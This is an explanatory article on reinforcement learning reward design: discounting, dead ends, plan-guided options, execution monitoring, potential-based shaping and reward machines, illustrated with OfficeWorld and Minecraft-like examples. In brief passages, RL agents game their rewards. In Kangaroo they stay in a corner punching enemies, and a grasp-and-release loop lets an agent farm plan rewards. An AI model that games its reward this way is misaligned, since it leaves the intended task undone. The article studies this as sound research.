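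Costs combined with discounting can also keep an agent from the goal, because an endless series of discounted costs has a finite total. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 per step forever totals 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the only way to the goal is a crossing that costs 15 and there is no bonus, the agent does better by pacing back and forth. Illanes and colleagues warn that a finite time limit can have the same effect even at γ = 1. If the attempt ends after ten steps, pacing costs 10 in total, so the agent still does better by not crossing.

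The OfficeWorld penalties are large enough for this to happen. If a ring of decorations surrounded the office and the robot stood just outside the ring with coffee, then at γ = 0.9 it would be penalized 10 for stepping on a decoration and 0.9 for the step into the office. Without a bonus, the robot would stay outside.

### Fewest steps on average

The claim that the discounted bonus minimizes expected steps is true in a deterministic environment. Each route there has a fixed length k, and γᵏ⁻¹ is largest for the shortest route. The claim can fail when outcomes are random, as a choice between two routes shows:

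| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 101 | Always 5 |
| Average steps | 11 | 5 |
| Return at γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Return at γ = 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

At γ = 0.9, route A has a return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and route B has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent picks route A, although route A takes more than twice as many steps on average. Both routes always reach the goal, so the example satisfies the conditions Illanes and colleagues set.

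This happens because a bonus's discounted value approaches zero the later it arrives but never becomes negative, so the slow outcome can't lower route A's return by more than 0.1, however long it takes. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) describes agents that discount as "optimistic in the face of uncertainty". At γ = 0.9, a route that always took 11 steps would be worth 0.35, but a gamble with the same average length is worth 0.90.

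*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) offers another way to understand the discounted bonus. If the agent's time has a 1 − γ chance of running out after each step, the discounted return is the probability that the agent reaches the goal before time runs out. At γ = 0.9 the agent has ten steps on average, and route A gives it the better chance of reaching the goal before time runs out.

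Penalizing each step doesn't help while γ is below 1. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a k-step run has a total discounted penalty of (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), and an agent that minimizes the expected total ranks the routes exactly as the discounted bonus does. At γ = 0.9, the expected total is about 1.9 for route A and 4.1 for route B. At γ = 1, the totals are 11 and 5, so the agent picks B.

Raising γ towards 1 also works. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that for tasks with a time limit and γ slightly below 1, the return from the discounted bonus is approximately

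p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Here p is the probability of success and L is the average number of steps in successful runs. When γ is close enough to 1, the agent chooses the policies with the highest p and uses L only to choose among them. Routes A and B both have p = 1, and B is quicker on average, so the agent switches to B once γ is above about 0.977. If B took 10 steps instead of 5, it would still be quicker on average, but the agent would switch to it only once γ was above about 0.9976.

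Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every finite environment has such a threshold below 1, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. The result about expected steps holds for any discount factor above it. But the threshold depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, and an engineer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities.

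### Goals that can become impossible

A proper policy has to succeed from every state. The goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {visited-B}⟩ has no proper policy, because the robot can't succeed once it has entered B. A state from which the goal can't be reached is called a dead end, and any memory fluent in G− can create one.

Undiscounted costs can still work if the robot can avoid the dead ends from its starting point. Koenig and Liu, who studied traps such as staircases for indoor robots, show that if some plan is certain to reach the goal from the start, the best plan under undiscounted costs is too. Neither discounted costs nor a discounted bonus has this property. Suppose the unlucky outcome on route A is a fall down a staircase instead of 100 extra steps. With the discounted bonus at γ = 0.9, the route is still worth 0.90, so the agent accepts a one-in-ten chance of permanent failure to save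 four steps. It takes the safe route only if γ is above about 0.974.

If every policy risks a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected undiscounted cost, so these costs can't be used to rank policies. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two remedies. One is a finite penalty D for failure. With a cost of 1 per step, the staircase gamble then costs 1 + 0.1D on average and the safe route costs 5, so the agent gambles whenever D is below 40. The agent must also be able to give up at any time by incurring D. Otherwise, a state with a slim chance of success could have a higher expected cost than a dead end.

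Their other remedy is to maximize the probability of success first, then choose the policy with the lowest cost among those that achieve it. This suits tasks where no finite penalty for failure is acceptable, such as their example of climbing Mount Everest. The two remedies lead to the same policy if D is large enough.

Maximizing the undiscounted bonus also maximizes the probability of success, but the bonus is the same however long the agent takes. Kolobov and colleagues illustrated the problem in a 2011 paper with the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Engineers may find it hard to assign a cost to each control-rod movement or to a failed shutdown, so they set all action costs to zero and give a reward of 1 for success. An agent can then insert and raise the same rod forever without penalty.

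A policy that does this has a return of 0, so it isn't optimal, but a Q-learning agent can still end up following it. In OfficeWorld, walking towards the office and walking away from it would both have an entry of 1 in the agent's table, because the robot can still succeed with certainty after either move. A robot that breaks such ties badly may never arrive. The starting values in the table can cause errors too. If two dead-end cells lead only to each other and all their entries start at 1, each cell's entries keep the other's at 1, so training never corrects them.

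A discount factor slightly below 1 breaks the ties, because every detour then lowers the return a little. If γ is high enough, the agent still favors a higher chance of success over a shorter path. The discounted bonus is therefore the more practical choice for tasks with dead ends, although no single γ is high enough for every environment.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) cites a proof that, when transition probabilities are unknown, no translation of "maximize the probability of reaching the goal" into discounted rewards always preserves even near-optimal policies. Without extra information, such as the smallest transition probability, a learning algorithm also can't guarantee a near-optimal policy after any finite number of samples, because it can't rule out a rare outcome it has never seen. The paper's algorithm works in stages, halving its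 guess at the smallest transition probability each time. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies, but how many stages this takes depends on the unknown environment.

### The numbers left to the designer

The engineer has to choose one set of numbers that works for every goal. If the robot can always recover from its mistakes, the safest choice is to penalize every move, with γ = 1 and R = 0. The engineer then has to decide only the relative sizes of the penalties, because doubling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. If only the decoration penalty rises from 10 to 20, the robot will take up to 19 extra steps to avoid a decoration, instead of up to 9.

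Step penalties can also speed up learning. If ordinary steps give no reward and the Q-table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the robot first reaches the goal, so the table gives it no guidance. With a penalty of 1 per step, actions the robot has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, which pushes it to explore. Earlier researchers had concluded that a simple learner could take exponentially long to find a goal. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that penalizing each action is enough to make the search tractable. Intermediate rewards for progress along a plan can also help, but they must meet separate conditions.

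Many reinforcement learning programs use γ below 1 to make learning converge or to reduce the noise in their estimates. The engineer must then set γ high enough for the agent to prioritize success. But if γ is extremely close to 1, the differences between policies become too small to detect reliably. With the discounted bonus, for example, the returns of routes A and B differ by only about 0.0006 at γ = 0.9999. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a value above the threshold but not too close to 1, because computers calculate with finite precision.

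Ayoub and colleagues found suitable values of γ by experiment. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with a correct answer as the goal and each token of reasoning (a word or part of a word) as a step. They first trained without discounting, then looked for the lowest γ that didn't reduce accuracy on the training problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. In a separate test with a smaller model, lowering γ shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy.

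An engineer could tune a robot's γ the same way, measuring how often the robot reaches the goal instead of how much reward it collects. The fluents allow only finitely many goals, so some γ below 1 is high enough for all of them. But a value tuned on coffee delivery may be too low for a task with a staircase nearby.

A single bonus is also hard to set for many tasks when penalties are discounted. In the example with the 15-point crossing and γ = 0.9, a bonus above 5 is enough when the crossing is the last step. If the crossing comes first and 20 ordinary steps follow it, discounting shrinks the bonus, so it has to be above about 106.

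If the agent may fail, the engineer has to set a failure penalty or choose a setting that puts success first. A time limit can also act as a failure penalty. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the learning algorithm treats a cut-off at 1,000 steps as the end of the task, never finishing gives a total penalty of about 1,000. The agent will then avoid any route to the goal with a higher total penalty.

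## Letting a plan choose which skill to learn and run

Once a program can compute the reward from the goal, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. Q-learning alone works, but it doesn't use the domain model's information about how to reach the goal. Illanes and colleagues use a plan to narrow the agent's choices. The planner determines which skills the task needs. The agent learns how to carry them out and, where the plan leaves the order open, which to run first.

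### The training loop

Before training starts, a planner finds a plan for the task. Each attempt then runs as follows:

1. The program looks up which symbolic actions the plan allows next.
2. The meta-controller picks one of them, based on the low-level state.
3. The option tied to that action chooses a move. The agent makes the move and receives a reward.
4. Every option updates its policy from that move, including the options that aren't running.
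5. If the running option has not reached its stopping condition, the loop returns to step 3.
6. If it has, the meta-controller updates its estimate for the action it picked, the program marks that action as done, and the loop returns to step 1.

Step 4 is possible because a Q-learning update for a move doesn't depend on why the agent made the move. Each option o has its own table, and the entry q_o(s, a) shifts towards

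r_o + γ max q_o(s′, a′)

where r_o is the option's own reward, and every entry is zero in a state where the option stops. Suppose the robot is on its way to the mail and steps into the office, at a cost of 1 and with γ = 1. For the option "walk to the office", that move reaches the stopping condition, so the target is −1. For the option "get the mail", the target is −1 plus that option's best estimate from the office cell. The same move also updates the options for visiting A, B, C and D, so these skills improve even while the agent is working on a task that involves only mail.

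The meta-controller learns more slowly, because it gets one update per option instead of one per move. If the option o ran for k moves and took the agent from s to s′, the entry q(s, o) shifts towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ max q(s′, o′)

With γ = 1, a walk of 11 ordinary steps gives a target of −11 plus the best estimate for whatever the agent does next. (The published pseudocode adds up the rewards without discounting them, which is correct only when γ = 1.)

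### Sequential and partial-order plans

A sequential plan allows only one action at a time, so the meta-controller has nothing to learn. The agent can use the plan as soon as its options work, but it has to follow the planner's order even if the resulting route is long.

Take the task of delivering coffee and mail. Suppose the robot is 2 steps from the mail and 11 from the coffee machine, which is 9 steps from the mail. The office is 5 steps from the mail and 6 from the coffee machine. The partial-order plan requires only that each pickup come before its delivery, which leaves four routes:

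| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| Coffee, mail, office | 11 + 9 + 5 = 25 |
| Mail, coffee, office | 2 + 9 + 6 = 17 |
| Coffee, office, mail, office | 11 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 27 |
| Mail, office, coffee, office | 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 |

The sequential plan get-coffee, get-mail, deliver-coffee, deliver-mail commits the robot to the 25-step route. With the partial-order plan, the meta-controller can start with either get-coffee or get-mail, and it can learn to get the mail first when the robot starts in this cell and the coffee first when it starts in others.

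An agent with the same options but no plan has many more sequences to choose from. If it can pick any of seven options at each decision, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences of four options, and most include a pointless trip to A, B, C or D. The agent has to learn by trial and error which sequences complete the task.

### Checking whether the plan still works

A skill can change facts that its symbolic action doesn't list, and the rest of the plan may then be unnecessary or impossible. Illanes and colleagues therefore built versions of their system with execution monitoring, which compares the current labels with what the rest of the plan requires.

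The program finds those needs by regression, which works backwards from the goal. Suppose the condition C = ⟨C+, C−⟩ has to hold after an action. Before the action, the agent then needs

R(C, a) = ⟨(C+ ∖ eff+) ∪ pre+, (C− ∖ eff−) ∪ pre−⟩

The agent no longer needs the facts that the action will supply, but it does need the action's preconditions. The formula applies only if the action undoes nothing that C requires, so C+ must share no fluent with eff−, and C− must share none with eff+. Otherwise, no starting state will work. Fritz and McIlraith, in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007), give the same rule for facts that must be true. The 2020 paper gives a different condition which, taken literally, requires every effect of the action to appear in C. That would rule out deliver-coffee for an ordinary coffee delivery, because the action also makes at-office true, which the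 goal doesn't mention.

Regressing the goal ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩ through deliver-coffee removes delivered-coffee, which the action makes true, and adds the action's precondition, have-coffee. The result is ⟨{have-coffee}, ∅⟩, so a robot that has coffee only needs to deliver it. Regressing the goal ⟨{delivered-coffee, have-coffee}, ∅⟩ through deliver-coffee fails because the action makes have-coffee false, so no plan for that goal can end with a delivery.

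Repeating the calculation for the whole coffee-and-mail plan gives one condition for each point in it:

| Fluents that must be true | What to do |
|---|---|
| delivered-coffee, delivered-mail | Stop, because the robot has reached the goal |
| delivered-coffee, have-mail | deliver-mail |
| have-coffee, have-mail | deliver-coffee |
| have-coffee | get-mail |
| none | get-coffee |

Fritz and McIlraith's algorithm reads such a list from the top and uses the first row that matches the current state. It therefore skips steps that luck has made unnecessary and goes back to an earlier step if the agent has lost something. If no row matches, it calls the planner for a new plan.

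This also helps with the faulty OfficeWorld model, where the plan for finishing at A with coffee is just get-coffee, which leaves the robot at the coffee machine. The plan's only condition, being at A, is then false, so the algorithm calls the planner, which returns visit-A. Because the monitor relies on the same faulty effects, it detects the error only after it happens.

A list based on one sequence can still waste effort. Suppose the coffee is already in the office and the robot is carrying nothing. Only the last row matches, so the robot fetches unneeded coffee. The partial-order plan also allows the sequence get-coffee, deliver-coffee, get-mail, deliver-mail. There, the last two actions need only delivered-coffee, so the robot can go straight to the mail.

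Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (2011), showed how to compute the conditions for every order without listing the orders. Their method starts with the goal and the full plan. It removes an action that no other action has to follow, regresses the goal through it, and repeats these steps on the remaining plan, covering every possible choice of action. The coffee-and-mail plan has nine such conditions, compared with five for the sequential version. The plan for visiting A, B, C and D has 16, one for each set of places already visited. The method then compiles the conditions into a diagram of yes-or-no tests that leads from any state to the matching action closest to the goal. On problems from planning competitions, this was 2 to 17 times faster than monitoring a sequential plan and up to 2.5 times more robust.

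Replanning at every decision avoids the need for stored conditions. Lee and colleagues call the planner with the current labels each time an option ends, then run the first action of the new plan. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar loop, which also updates the model whenever the low-level agent reports something new. To limit side effects, Lee and colleagues penalize an option for each fact it changes that its symbolic action should leave alone, in addition to a penalty at every step until it stops.

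In the tests, agents had to find keys, unlock doors and cross up to nine rooms. The version using the PPO learning algorithm was the only method to make steady progress in the four-room and nine-room tasks, ahead of ordinary PPO and a hierarchical method based on reward machines. But its options also received the extra penalties, which give feedback at every step, while the environment rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from that of more frequent rewards. A version using double DQN, another learning algorithm, made no notable progress even in the simplest task, so a planner doesn't guarantee that the options will learn.

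### What a plan rules out

Restricting the agent's choices speeds up learning, but the best policy may be among the choices it loses. Illanes and colleagues prove a ranking of the best policy that each method allows:

unrestricted ≥ options only ≥ partial-order plan ≥ sequential plan

The proof assumes a consistent domain model, a plan that reaches the goal from the starting state, and either undiscounted costs or a goal bonus with no other rewards. It relies on each method allowing every policy that the next one allows. An agent that may run its options in any order can follow the partial-order plan, and the partial-order plan includes the sequential one as a special case.

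The coffee machines show how an agent can miss the best policy. Suppose one machine is 3 steps from the robot and 14 from the office, while the other is 5 steps from the robot and 6 from the office. The best route uses the second machine and takes 11 steps. But the get-coffee option learns to reach coffee in as few steps as possible, so it goes to the first machine, and the whole trip takes 17. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such options "myopic" because their training ignores what happens after they stop.

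An agent with no plan can sometimes work around this. If B is on the way to the second machine and one step from it, the agent can run "go to B" and then "get coffee". The second machine is the nearest one to B, so the trip takes 11 steps again. A plan for delivering coffee does not need a visit to B, so an agent that follows either kind of plan still takes 17 steps. The gap between partial-order and sequential plans comes from the order of the errands, as with the 17-step and 25-step routes in the coffee-and-mail example.

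The ranking does not cover the versions with monitoring. Illanes and colleagues note that the best monitored policy may beat the best options-only policy or fall below the best sequential one. A monitored agent can do worse, for example, by choosing the remaining plan with the fewest symbolic actions when one with more actions needs fewer moves. Monitored agents are certain to reach the goal only if the monitor never switches back to a longer remaining plan. Otherwise, a skill that keeps undoing an earlier step could trap the agent in a loop.

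*SCALAR* reduces the myopia by training skills together. When the agent runs several skills in a row, rewards from the later ones also help train the earlier ones. In Craftax, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, the skill for collecting iron learns not to rush towards the ore if that would leave the agent weak and next to an enemy, even though the symbolic effect "has iron" would be the same. The planner still fixes the order of the skills, so the agent can't pause one to work on another. A skill trained this way may also work less well in a new task where a different skill follows it.

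### The 2020 experiments

Illanes and colleagues tested their method on four tasks in OfficeWorld and four in a Minecraft-like grid, ordered roughly by difficulty. *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) lists the OfficeWorld tasks as delivering mail, delivering coffee, delivering both, and visiting A, B, C and D. Each agent trained on one task for 5 million steps before moving to the next. Agents with options kept them from task to task but started each task with a new meta-controller, while the Q-learning agent kept nothing. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and measured performance from fixed starting positions.

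In the last OfficeWorld task, the results were:

| Method | Training steps on this task | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | About 10 steps longer than the best route |
| Options without a plan | At least 1.8 million to match the partial-order plan | At best, about 5 steps longer than the best route |
| Q-learning | 3.85 million | Optimal |

The figure of 70,000 steps leaves out most of the training. The options, including those for visiting A, B, C and D, had already learned from 15 million steps on the three earlier tasks, because every option learns from every move. The fair comparison is with the agent that had the same kind of options and trained on the same earlier tasks, but had no plan. It needed about 26 times as many steps on the new task, which is strong evidence that the plan itself helped. The comparison with Q-learning shows the combined benefit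 of the plan and the earlier training. An engineer with only one task to solve would not get that benefit in so few steps.

The final quality matches the ranking, but the ranking may not be the reason. If the last task was the tour of the four places, the best solution takes the shortest walks between them in the best order, and the partial-order plan allows every order. The plan's restriction would then add no steps, and the 10 extra steps would come from imperfect learning.

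The Minecraft-like grid was a harder test. The agent collected raw materials such as wood and iron and took them to different locations to make tools and goods. To get a gem, for example, it first had to make a pickaxe. The domain model was inconsistent because crossing a tool bench turns wood into a plank. An agent without monitoring has already marked "get wood" as done when this happens, so the plan doesn't send it back for more.

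Agents with sequential plans reached reasonable results there after very little training, but those with partial-order plans did no better than agents with options and no plan. Monitoring made the partial-order agents much better, although they still didn't settle on high-quality policies. In OfficeWorld, monitoring only made the results of sequential plans slightly more stable. This makes sense because accidents in that environment are usually harmless. For example, a robot that crosses the office too early delivers something it had to deliver anyway.

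These experiments are good evidence that a plan can greatly reduce the training for a new task when the agent already has the skills it needs. They also show that extra freedom in a plan can hurt when the model is wrong. But both environments were small grids with exact labels, where the agent could store its estimates in tables.

### Practising only what the plan needs

The agents in the 2020 experiments trained all their options at once. In a larger environment, a plan can also determine which skill the agent should practise next. *SCALAR* runs a planner and picks the first skill in the plan that the agent hasn't learned. The agent then follows a second plan, made of skills it already has, to reach a state where it can start the new one. It practises the new skill until it succeeds in 30% of attempts, then moves to the next.

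Long plans make learning a new skill slow, because the agent spends most of each attempt repeating old skills. To avoid this, the system can save the state of the game when the new skill's preconditions first hold, and start later attempts from there. This requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, so it doesn't work on a physical robot.

After a billion frames, agents trained this way collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts in the simpler version of Craftax, compared with 46.9% for the best agent without skills. In the full game they reached the Gnomish Mines, a deep level, in 9.1% of attempts, while the competing agents never did. Without the saved states, the figure was 1.3%. (The system also used successful attempts to correct its domain model, which contributed to these results.)

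The plan hurt performance on an easier task, entering the dungeon. The plan-guided agents succeeded in 58.4% of attempts, compared with 96.5% for the best competitor. Fighting is not a precondition for entering the dungeon, so the plan-guided agents skipped it. The other agents received rewards for every achievement in the game, so they learned to fight and survived more often. A domain model that lists only what is strictly necessary can leave out skills that make success more likely.

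### Hiding irrelevant facts from each skill

In the 2020 system, every option bases its moves on the full low-level state. The option for getting coffee therefore learns separate estimates depending on whether the robot has visited C, even though that doesn't affect the route. OfficeWorld has up to 55,296 low-level states. A pickup skill depends only on the robot's position, the object's position and whether the robot has the object. For an object in a known place, that makes 108 × 2 = 216 combinations.

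RePReL, Kokel and colleagues' system, removes the irrelevant facts. An engineer specifies which facts influence which others during each symbolic action. In a taxi example, the engineer specifies that during a pickup, only the locations of the taxi and the passenger being picked up affect whether that passenger gets in. A program starts from the facts that affect the reward and adds the facts that influence them, up to a fixed depth. The agent sees only those facts while it runs the skill for that action. If the engineer's specifications are correct and the depth is sufficient, the best policy for the reduced state is also best for the full one. If the engineer forgets an influence, the agent can't see a fact it needs.

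Kokel and colleagues compared RePReL with options without a plan and with the sequential version of the 2020 system, using that system's original code. In OfficeWorld, RePReL reached the best possible reward on the first task in under 10,000 steps, and the other two methods hadn't reached it after 30,000. It also learned the other three tasks in under 15,000 steps each. RePReL learned faster than the 2020 system even though it updates only the running skill at each step, while the 2020 system updates every option.

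The taxi tests show a second benefit, which is that agents trained to take one passenger to a destination could then serve two or three without further training. The pickup skill receives the location of the passenger to collect but not the passenger's identity, so the agent can reuse it for new passengers. In the 2020 system, the agent has one option for each of the four possible locations.

The improvement was also clear in a Minecraft-like grid and in a world of locked boxes. But training on each task stopped after 30,000 steps in OfficeWorld and 50,000 in the Minecraft-like grid, compared with 5 million in the 2020 experiments. The tests show that RePReL learns faster, but they give little evidence of how the methods would compare after long training. Kokel and colleagues also left out partial-order plans to avoid training a meta-controller.

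### Removing the guidance after pretraining

An agent can also use symbolic guidance at the start and drop it later, which makes the best policy available again. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) did this with three Atari games. It chose skills with logical rules instead of a planner, so the choice depended on the current facts and involved no planning toward a goal. In *Donkey Kong*, for example, the rules are to climb if nothing is nearby, jump if a barrel is close, and use the hammer if there is one on the level.

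During pretraining, a gate mixes moves proposed by the rules and their options with moves proposed by a neural network, and the network learns from the combined play. The network then trains on the ordinary game score, without the rules.

The game *Kangaroo* shows why the guidance matters. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor to reach a baby kangaroo, but can also collect points by staying in a corner and punching enemies. The table compares agents based on PPO and on C51, another standard algorithm:

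| Agent | Average score | Reached the fourth floor |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 14,592 | 0% |
| C51 alone | 13,854 | 0% |
| Rules and options alone | 2,238 | 30% |
| PPO network combined with the rules | 5,351 | 50% |
| C51 network after pretraining | 8,193 | 100% |

The agents that never left the first floor had the highest scores in this table, a clear case of specification gaming. Giving PPO the same symbolic facts without the rules didn't help. It scored 14,247 and also stayed in the corner. So the agent needed both the facts and guidance about what to do with them.

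After the second stage, the PPO network's average score rose to 131,842 in *Kangaroo* and 216,793 in *Donkey Kong*, where PPO alone scored 4,536. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the network scored 1,802 after pretraining, below the 3,247 of PPO alone, and 4,759 after the second stage. Ye and colleagues suggest their rules or options for *Seaquest* may have been poor. The floor counts cover only agents that had not been through the second stage, so they don't show whether an agent keeps climbing once it trains on the score alone.

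The method still depends on hand-written rewards. Domain experts chose the options, modified the games to make each skill easier to practise, and wrote a reward function for each skill. One function gave 20 points for reaching certain positions while climbing. In a taskable environment, a program would compute those rewards from the options' stopping conditions.

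## Paying rewards along a plan

A plan can also help an agent that has no options and no meta-controller. The program gives the agent a small reward whenever it completes a step of the plan, but the agent can still make any move. The agent may pursue these rewards instead of the task's goal, as it could with the grasp-and-release loop in the published Meta-World machine.

### Rewards that cancel out

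Potential-based shaping removes this risk. An engineer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns each state a number, usually higher for states nearer the goal. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls, so going round in a loop earns nothing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding F does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the engineer chooses. It also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

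Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, took the potential from a plan. The plan predicts a symbolic state after each action, and Φ(s) is the position in the plan of the symbolic state that matches s. Take the three-step plan get-coffee, get-mail, deliver-both. The potential is 0 at the start, 1 once the robot has coffee and 2 once it has both items. Here is a six-move run with γ = 0.9, where the potential returns to 0 when the attempt ends:

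| Move | Event | Φ before | Φ after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks up coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Ordinary step | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Picks up mail | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Ordinary step | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | Delivers both | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The −2 cancels what the robot gained earlier, so it is not a net penalty for finishing. After discounting, the six values are 0, 0.81, −0.081, 0.583, −0.131 and −1.181, which add up to zero. In general, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

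Shaping helps the robot by giving it feedback long before its first delivery. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, for Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to filling the Q-table with the potentials before training. The agent then starts with higher estimates for states further along the plan.

### What the guarantee requires

Suppose an attempt starts in s₀ and ends after N moves in s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that

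shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for all policies, so it can't change their ranking, but γᴺΦ(s_N) can because different policies may end in different states. In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. It therefore chooses the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

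The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, though the same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it. The rule also covers time limits, so a robot that runs out of time while holding the coffee and mail loses the reward it gained for collecting them. An earlier proposal set only the last shaping reward to zero, but this moves the problem back one step because the states just before the end can also have different potentials.

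The original proof also assumes that the potential depends only on the current state, but Grześ and Kudenko's potential sometimes depends on earlier states too. Many states match no point in the plan. Giving them a potential of zero would penalize the agent for leaving the plan, even to find a better route. Grześ and Kudenko instead give such a state the potential of the last plan state the agent visited, so the same state can have a potential of 1 in one attempt and 2 in another.

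One way to restore the guarantee is to count this memory as part of the state. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots, proves that the guarantee then holds for potentials that depend on both state and memory. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of actions in the combined state, and the original reward ignores the memory, so the policies that were best before are still best. For a plan, the memory is a single number, the position of the last plan state visited. *PlatoLTL* (2026) uses the same idea for tasks written in linear temporal logic, with a potential that depends on the environment and on an automaton that tracks the task.

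A potential can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds in this case, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result. The intermediate terms cancel as long as the program uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. But frequent changes can make learning less stable, so Grześ and Kudenko keep each off-plan symbolic state at the highest potential it has had.

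An engineer could avoid needing memory by defining the potential with the conditions from execution monitoring. The potential would be the furthest point in the plan from which the current labels allow the rest of the plan to succeed. It would then depend only on the current state, and states where no condition holds could be given any fixed potential.

### What shaping achieved in tests

Grześ and Kudenko tested their method in a 13 × 18 maze with six flags spread over several rooms. An attempt ended when the agent reached the exit, and the reward was proportional to the number of flags it had collected. The best plan had 16 steps, such as moving to a room or taking a flag. An agent could easily settle for a short route that collected a single flag.

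With SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, this happened in all ten runs without shaping. With plan-based shaping, agents learned to collect all six flags in some runs but not all. Shaping preserves the best policy but does not guarantee that the agent finds it. DynaQ, which also learns a model of the environment and practises on simulated moves, collected an average of 5.4 flags without shaping and all six in every run with plan-based shaping.

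Grześ and Kudenko also tried a potential based on the best route from each of the 448 symbolic states, which rewarded progress along many routes. Although it contained more information than a single plan, agents using SARSA, a simple learning algorithm, did much worse with it in a large maze. In one run, the agent visited 202 symbolic states, compared with 106 with a single plan. Grześ and Kudenko's explanation is that the agent spread its practice over too many long routes, and the short route with one flag looked best before the agent had learned any of the others well.

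Illanes and colleagues added Grześ and Kudenko's potential to ordinary Q-learning and to an agent with options but no plan. The potential had limited effect in the Minecraft-like grid and no discernible effect in OfficeWorld.

The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. The potential rises by 1 for each completed action, and every ordinary move carries a penalty of 1, so completing an action offsets just one move. An engineer could multiply the potential by 10 or 100 without changing the best policy.

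Another likely reason is that the labels have to match a predicted state exactly. If the robot crosses A on its way to the coffee, visited-A stays true for the rest of the attempt. The states predicted for the coffee plan don't include it, so none of the later ones match and the potential stops rising. The conditions from execution monitoring would help too, because they leave out facts that the rest of the plan doesn't need.

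### Turning a plan into a reward machine

Shaping leaves the agent free to ignore the plan. A reward machine built from a plan can be stricter, because the agent completes the task only by taking the machine to its final state. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, explain the difference with a robot that has to build a bridge in a Minecraft-like grid. It can build an iron bridge at a factory or a rope bridge at a toolshed:

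| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| get-wood | none | has-wood | none |
| get-iron | none | has-iron | none |
| get-grass | none | has-grass | none |
| use-factory | has-wood, has-iron | has-bridge | has-wood, has-iron |
| use-toolshed | has-wood, has-grass | has-bridge | has-wood, has-grass |

The sequential plan get-wood, get-iron, use-factory gives a chain of four machine states. A robot that reaches the iron first makes no progress, because the machine's first transition requires wood. The partial-order plan for the iron bridge allows the materials in either order, so its machine needs five states: nothing yet, wood only, iron only, both materials, and bridge built.

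Here the agent learns individual moves for each pair of position and reward machine state, so it isn't limited to options trained in isolation. In the earlier example with two coffee machines, it could learn the 11-step route. But the reward machine for the iron bridge still excludes the rope bridge, even if the agent starts next to the grass and the toolshed.

### Allowing every plan

Varricchione and colleagues' maximally permissive reward machine includes all the partial-order plans for a goal. A program builds it as follows:

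1. It works backwards from the goal. For each fact that the plan still needs, it tries every action that can make the fact true, and adds that action's preconditions to the list of needs.
2. If an action would undo a fact that another action needs, the program adds an ordering constraint. The harmful action must come before the fact becomes true or after the plan has used it.
3. When a plan has no unmet needs, the program saves it and goes back to try the remaining choices.
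4. It lists every order of actions that the saved plans allow. Each unfinished sequence of planning states becomes a machine state, and one more state represents success.

The bridge task has two partial-order plans, one for each kind of bridge, and four possible sequences. The resulting machine has nine states: one for the start, three for the first material collected, four for the first two materials in a particular order, and one for success.

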